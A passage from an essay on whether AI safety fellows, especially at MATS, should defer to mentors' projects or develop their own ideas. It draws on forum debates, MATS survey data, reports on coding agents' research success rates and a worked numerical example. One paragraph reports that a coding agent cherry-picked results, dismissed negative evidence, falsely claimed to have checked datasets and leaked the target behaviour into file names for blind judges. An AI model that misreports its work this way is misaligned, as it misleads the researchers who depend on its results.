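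Kulveit presented the history as an anecdote and a guess, and named no physicist who had given up a promising question. Even if his account is accurate, it doesn't show how often the questions students abandon are good ones. So Shah's bet against any particular junior researcher could be right most of the time while the field still loses a few very good ideas.

Another commenter in the thread recalled an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told beginners to trust their intuitions. Hinton reasoned that people with good intuitions should follow them whatever others think, and people with bad ones won't be good researchers anyway. The commenter was suspicious of this argument, because Hinton may just have been lucky with neural networks. But they worried that advice to defer could be right for most researchers and still harm the field, if a few people with excellent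 early taste produce most revolutionary progress. Shah thought Hinton's advice was wrong. Kulveit thought that Hinton, like Shevlane, was mostly advising his past self.

### Time to think during a fellowship

In 2026, a researcher described one-to-one conversations with about 75 fellows from five programmes: ERA, IAPS, GovAI, LASR and Pivotal. The researcher thought a large fraction of fellows couldn't explain at least one threat model in detail, predict what a top alignment researcher would say about a new question, or write down their own threat model and notice where they were deferring. A chemist can do useful work without knowing why chemistry matters, because chemists know how to find the next question. The researcher argued that alignment has no procedure for finding the next question, so fellows who can't say why alignment is hard can't tell whether their project matters.

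The researcher gave four causes. Fellowships last 8 to 12 weeks, barely enough time to get a project going. Most mentors have an agenda, and fellows who want to be good mentees will carry out a well-defined project instead of spending three weeks questioning its premise. A decent share of mentors, though, let fellows do roughly what they want. Employers can judge a legible output, such as a paper, more easily than a better understanding of the problem. Finally, it is embarrassing to admit on a selective AI safety programme that you don't know why AI is dangerous, so the most confused fellows are the least likely to say so.

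These conversations are good evidence that the problem exists, but they can't show how common it is. The researcher didn't report asking everyone the same questions or counting the answers. Governance fellows made up most of the sample, and MATS was not among the programmes. The researcher also identified with the typical confused fellow and admitted to projecting. The conversations don't show that fellowships caused the confusion, since the fellows may have been just as confused when they arrived. They also don't show that fellows who can explain a threat model go on to do better research.

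The post recommends three exercises:

- Write an argument for why AI poses an existential risk, starting from a blank page and without consulting references. The places where you get stuck are probably where you have been deferring.
- Spend perhaps five hours a week reading one senior researcher closely, until you can predict what they would say about a new question and why.
- Set yourself the goal of explaining at least one threat model to a smart person outside the field by the end of the fellowship.

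A fellow can do all three while working on a mentor's project. Even the reading would take only about an eighth of a full working week.

But a clear threat model may not help much with choosing a project. One commenter replied with a simple threat model, in which people will lose control of anything they build that is smarter than any human, pursues goals, learns from experience and can be copied cheaply. The commenter's main conclusion was that people shouldn't build it. Someone with this view could pass the researcher's test and still not know whether to work on interpretability or AI control.

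The researcher also conceded some truth in the view that the best way to understand the problem might be to do a lot of research with good mentors, run experiments and hit dead ends. This fits the experience of Nanda, who nearly left the field while trying to settle his views first. The researcher thought a fellowship that pushes for output is probably better than one that produces 30 deeply confused people and no papers, and therefore asked programmes only to make more space for thinking.

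MATS has tried to do this. In the comments under *AI safety undervalues founders*, the post's author, who helps run MATS, said it had offered strategy workshops and reading groups many times, but that they drew less engagement than its seminars. Another commenter suspected fellows were too busy competing for extension funding. The author replied that the pressure might not be that large, since most fellows get an extension.

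In *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, Sara Price, a fellow, called the extension the most valuable part of MATS because it was less structured and left more time to explore independently. But many fellows also said the extension was often the only time they produced legible work, so they have to divide it between independent thinking and finishing papers.

### A mentor who selected for thinking

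One mentor, apparently Richard Ngo, tried to reduce this pressure through his choice of fellows. In the same comment thread under *AI safety undervalues founders*, he said he wanted more people trying to understand very deeply how intelligence works. A large majority of the projects at a recent MATS poster session had looked fairly shallow to him. He accepted that deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months, but few projects seemed to him to be even heading in that direction. He named one fellow, Tom Ringstrom, as an exception, although he thought Ringstrom's core assumptions were wrong.

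He contrasted this with his 2017 internship with the alignment researcher Owain Evans, when he basically sat and thought about AI safety for three months. He wrote some blog posts but nothing particularly legible. He thinks this nudged him towards thinking more deeply later, though he finds it hard to say how much it helped. For his latest MATS cohort, he chose people who seemed happy to think for the whole period without feeling much pressure to produce legible outputs. He did not yet know the results when he wrote this.

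If the mentor is Ngo, this is a notable change of emphasis from his 2023 advice to start with hands-on work. The two positions are compatible if only a few people suit this kind of work and a mentor can identify them. The mentor also picked these fellows partly for their temperament, so even a good result wouldn't show that most fellows would benefit from the same freedom.

The MATS leader said that most technical mentors, including those a prominent critic of MATS rates highly, seem to care mainly about research ability and think people can learn strategy and taste on the job. The critic agreed that people often can, but thought that many MATS mentors who do good research don't necessarily know what matters most for the field. If so, a fellow could learn to do excellent research from such a mentor and still need to look elsewhere for help choosing a question.

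Newcomers who want to use a fellowship to develop their own ideas may struggle to find a suitable stream. One person without a PhD or coding skills told one mentor that they would have loved to apply to a stream where they could think, write and be challenged until they had a thesis worth pursuing. They were unsure about applying at all because most mentors seemed to want help testing very specific hypotheses.

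## What the disagreement turns on, and the evidence

MATS wants fellows to learn from their mentors without simply adopting their conclusions. In a 2023 post for MATS, Ryan Kidd, who helps run the programme, wrote that staff told fellows to "download but don't defer", encouraged them to "own" their projects, and required a research plan with a threat model and a theory of change. Several fellows switched mentors during the programme when their interests diverged.

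Fellows also spent far more time with each other than with their mentors, so MATS tried to mix the streams in housing and discussion groups, although each stream generally shared an office. MATS also invited seminar speakers who disagreed with one another.

Kidd was trying to avoid two failures. If nobody learns from experts, the field fills with naive, overconfident people who repeat basic mistakes. To prevent this, MATS selected fellows who could absorb a mentor's way of thinking. But if everybody defers to their mentors, the field gets stuck in its existing paradigms, so MATS also gave fellows reasons and occasions to question them.

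One commenter thought newcomers should still defer by default, at least at first. They believed naive opinions spread partly because newcomers learn from other inexperienced people, and they wanted more mentors who are willing to teach and don't see deference as bad. They also argued that anyone who thinks the field is making progress should expect it to contain more and more people worth deferring to. That argument won't persuade someone like TsviBT, who doubts that the field has made much progress on the hardest problems.

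It is hard to tell whether MATS's approach works, because a fellow can copy the mentor's threat model into their research plan. MATS (2026) analyzed selection data and found that reviewers' scores for research plans correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings of the same fellows, and that the correlation fell over successive cohorts. The plans might reveal independent thinking that mentors don't reward, or the scores might just be noisy.

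### Whether the field lacks ideas or execution

Ethan Perez thinks some existing agendas are at least somewhat promising but have too few people working on them. He says a researcher who executes quickly and well could, for example, double the amount of good work on one of them. If so, a fellow can do a lot of good without an original idea.

Perez often starts from what current methods make possible and sees where it leads, which he calls forward-chaining. He also likes the alternative, back-chaining, which starts from the problem researchers eventually need to solve and works backwards to a project. He gives as an example his work on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when they see a trigger.

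A critic replied that researchers should not imitate Perez when choosing projects. The critic understood his method as picking whatever seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people are talking about. The critic expected this to produce publications reliably but make almost no difference, because someone else would probably have done something similar anyway.

Perez accepted part of this. He said people who don't like his research shouldn't take his advice on choosing projects. He also said forward-chaining is the wrong approach for anyone who thinks existing agendas are weak or already get more work than they deserve. A fellow who follows his argument therefore still needs at least a rough opinion on whether the mentor's agenda is promising and whether it is short of people.

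The second of these is easier to check. A fellow can ask the mentor who else is working on the question and what would happen to the project if nobody in the stream took it. The critic's objection is weak if the mentor has wanted the experiment done for a year and nobody has started, but strong if three other groups are about to publish.

A fellow's own idea can fail this check too. The fellow who worked on Team Shard in early 2026 had two good ideas that other people were already pursuing, and he found out only by chatting with other fellows at dinner. He would have pursued both if he hadn't been at MATS. Someone working alone on an original idea may unknowingly duplicate unpublished work.

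Whether an agenda is promising is much harder to settle. In a comment on Kidd's late-2025 post *AI safety undervalues founders*, one researcher said that MATS had replaced almost all of its mentors who worked on the real problems in technical alignment with mentors working on "useless but easy problems". Kidd replied that this referred to two mentors, that both did important research, and that the decision had been hard. The researcher later called the comment a very low-effort criticism and said they mostly disagreed with the field as a whole.

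Kidd also said that MATS relies heavily on a committee of experts to choose its mentors, so a fellow who trusts MATS to have picked a good agenda is trusting the committee. The committee's approval is some evidence that an agenda is worth pursuing, but weak evidence for anyone who thinks the field's experts are making the same mistake.

### Whether understanding comes from doing research

If people pick up a good understanding of AI risk while doing research, a fellow can start on the mentor's project and expect to develop their own views along the way. If they don't, a fellow could become a skilled researcher and still be unable to say which problems matter.

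Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, raised this problem in the same thread. He said by the end of a MATS programme, half of the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. He thought they might be better at machine learning than earlier fellows but were worse contributors to the field. He also thought the quality of the typical fellow had fallen over the last few cohorts.

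Kidd thought, from his own experience, that the claim about half the fellows was wrong. He said MATS had become much more selective, accepting 4.3% of applicants in summer 2025, down from 33% in summer 2022, and that measures of technical ability had risen consistently. The acceptance rate did not reassure Habryka. He worried that people were learning to look good to the selection process, and he expected more of that as competition grew.

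Kidd and Habryka did agree on some points. Kidd granted that mentors increasingly choose fellows for their ability to execute research, and that the average fellow now spends much more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than three years earlier. He thought this was a good thing. Habryka accepted that people can often learn strategy on the job, but he was still very pessimistic about recruiting people who don't seem to care about existential risk.

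Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth MATS cohorts gave a more mixed account. They said that some people in the later cohort seemed never to have really thought about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it. They guessed that quality had fallen slightly, though the earlier cohort had more very incompetent people. One explanation in the thread was that most people with a long-standing interest in AI safety had already attended, so larger and later cohorts would include fewer of them. In that case, the fellows who can't explain the risk may have been unable to explain it before they joined.

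MATS's data don't clearly support either man. Kidd had listed mentors' ratings among the measures he said were rising. But MATS found that the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over the four cohorts before summer 2026, with no sign of a steady rise or fall.

Those ratings also measure little of a fellow's strategic understanding. According to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, each rating averages four scores, for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. Mentors who score a fellow highly on one tend to score them highly on all four, so a fellow who runs excellent experiments may also get a generous score for safety knowledge.

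MATS tested the research taste of 393 applicants for summer 2026 by having them evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that streams ranked 47% of those who exceeded expectations on the test as candidates, compared with 12% of those who fell below expectations. But the test scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with the applicants' scores for research, technical and interpersonal skills.

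If research experience reliably produced taste, the more skilled applicants should have done better on the test. But they had all passed a screen based on the skills score, which makes a correlation harder to detect. MATS also had no mentor ratings for that cohort yet, so it couldn't check whether people who did well on the test went on to choose better projects.

This evidence is thin, but it gives fellows some reason not to assume that they will gain understanding without working at it. The researcher who spoke to about 75 fellows on other programmes had the same concern. The fellow from the two cohorts suggested having applicants answer basic questions without internet access, such as why training an AI system by reward might give it a drive to seek power. If MATS asked such questions at the start and end of the programme, it would learn much more than Habryka and Kidd could from their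 impressions.

### What AI agents leave for junior researchers

The case for starting on a mentor's project relies partly on execution being a valuable skill, but AI agents are now taking over some of that work. Kidd suggested in the thread that mentors might start to value knowledge of AI safety strategy more as AI replaces or supplements "iterators", his term for people who run experiments on established agendas. He also thought demand could surge for "connectors", who create new agendas, because agents would make their theoretical ideas easier to test.

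Employers have similar expectations. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical AI safety. Organisations strongly preferred iterators at the time, but expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical execution and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. These are forecasts, and MATS had not formally checked how accurate its similar 2024 report had proved.

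Agents have improved quickly since those interviews. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's own research. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

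Agents' success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs and serves models. A fellow who mainly monitors training runs therefore has more reason to worry than one who builds difficult infrastructure.

Agents have taken over less of the work of choosing what to study. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers an earlier OpenAI report, notes that researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning between January and August 2026. Agents may have been bad at planning, or researchers may have preferred to do it themselves.

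OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' research judgement in November, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited humans with the ideas they discussed from the work on GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in coming up with ideas would last.

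The Team Shard fellow gave a more detailed account of poor judgement. He used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and later 4.7, for all his coding. It wrote working code quickly, but it cherry-picked results, dismissed negative evidence as noise and claimed to have checked datasets it had barely looked at. When he asked it to have other agents judge blindly what behaviour a dataset contained, it often included the behaviour in the file name. He once tried running four serious experiments at once, and all four had critical logical flaws because he couldn't keep track of them well enough to supervise Claude.

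Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, so a fellow starting in January 2027 may not see these particular mistakes. But someone still has to notice when an experiment doesn't test what it's supposed to. MATS's interviewees said senior engineers were much better at this than junior ones, who often accepted AI-written code uncritically.

For a newcomer, this weakens the case for spending years on execution alone. Someone who follows Shah's advice to defer for about three years could finish just as the junior jobs they trained for are disappearing. Agents also make it easier to try out one's own ideas. But a newcomer who has never run a careful experiment would have trouble catching an agent's errors, and a well-defined project with a mentor is a good way to learn how. If agents soon become better than people at choosing questions too, research taste will also lose some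 of its value.

### A worked example

The following invented numbers illustrate how the choice depends on how good a fellow's ideas are and how long they take to test.

Suppose a mentor offers a project that has a 50% chance of being good, and the fellow would spend all 12 weeks on it. The fellow could instead spend five weeks testing five of their own ideas, one a week, and the remaining seven weeks on a good one if they find one. Team Shard also explored for about five weeks. Assume that a good idea produces value in proportion to the weeks spent on it and that a bad idea produces nothing.

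The mentor's project gives an average of 0.5 × 12 = 6 weeks of good work. If each of the fellow's five ideas has a 10% chance of being good, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. That gives an average of 0.41 × 7 = 2.9 weeks. The two options are equally valuable if a week of work on a good idea of the fellow's is worth about 2.1 times (6 ÷ 2.9) as much as a week on a good idea of the mentor's.

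If the mentor comments on a longer list of ideas before the fellow picks five, and this raises each one's chance of being good to 20%, the chance of finding at least one good idea rises to 67%. The fellow's idea then has to be worth only about 1.3 times as much. Shah and Kulveit guess that most newcomers' early ideas are bad, which makes figures this low plausible.

The fellow can also spend the last seven weeks on the mentor's project if all five ideas fail. With this option, the fellow loses much less by exploring, as the last column shows.

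| Chance that each idea is good | Chance of at least one good idea in five | Value needed, relative to the mentor's idea | Value needed with the mentor's project as a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 20% | 67% | 1.3 times | 1.0 times |

Faster testing helps about as much as better ideas. If agents let the fellow test ten ideas in the same five weeks, and each idea has a 10% chance of being good, the chance of finding at least one good idea is 65%. Without a fallback, a good idea again needs to be worth about 1.3 times as much as the mentor's.

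But the example assumes that a week is enough to tell a good idea from a bad one. If each idea has a 10% chance of being good and the fellow fails to recognise half of the good ones, the chance of finding one falls from 41% to 23%, and the value needed rises from 2.1 to 3.8 times. The example also ignores that a mentor might give more help on the mentor's own project, and that the fellow could drop that project early if it goes badly.

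Most importantly, it leaves out how much the fellow's research taste improves. Someone who tests five ideas practices choosing five times, while someone on an assigned project may get no practice. If that practice makes the fellow even slightly better at choosing projects for the next ten years, it could easily matter more than anything they produce in 12 weeks. But Nanda thinks people learn to generate good ideas over months, so five quick tests may teach them less than completing one project.

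### What MATS's alumni figures show

Data on outcomes for past fellows could in principle show which choice works better. In its call for summer 2026 applications, MATS reported that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded AI safety startups. In an earlier announcement, MATS gave the same percentages, but only for alumni who had graduated before 2025.

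These are good results for a training programme, but they can't settle this question because there is no comparison group of similar people who didn't attend. MATS accepts a small fraction of its applicants, and many of those it accepts would probably have entered the field anyway. MATS surveyed its summer 2023 cohort, and half of the fellows said they might have done independent research that summer if they hadn't been accepted.

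The figures also don't separate fellows who worked on a mentor's project from those who chose their own. Even if they did, someone can have a job in AI safety without working on the right problem, which is what Habryka and Kidd disagree about.

The share of founders does not reliably measure independence. Several alumni told MATS in an earlier survey that they had started organisations to pursue a specific research agenda, but a founder may have developed that agenda on a mentor's project, on their own, or after leaving. In the thread under Kidd's post, Nanda recommended gaining some experience in the field before founding an organisation, because founders constantly have to judge what is best without a mentor to defer to. Kidd thought that founding, like research, is best learned by doing.

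In a 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. The 123 respondents most often cited better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from the mentor (21). The survey was voluntary and attracted mostly engaged and successful alumni. The answers suggest that fellows have a lot to gain from a mentor's good opinion, whether the project was the mentor's idea or their own. In the 2025 interviews, employers likewise told MATS that they put most weight on recommendations from researchers they trust. But they said that three months is often too short to tell whether someone is independent or only works well under close supervision. A fellow who pursues their own idea with an engaged mentor can offer employers both a recommendation and evidence of independence.

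Applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort, and MATS thinks much of the rest depends on things like the project and the fit between fellow and mentor. MATS could collect much better evidence by recording who proposed each project and comparing the fellows' work a few years later. More confident fellows would probably choose their own projects more often, which would bias the comparison. To avoid this, MATS could ask for volunteers who are happy with either option and randomly choose which of them start on the mentor's project.
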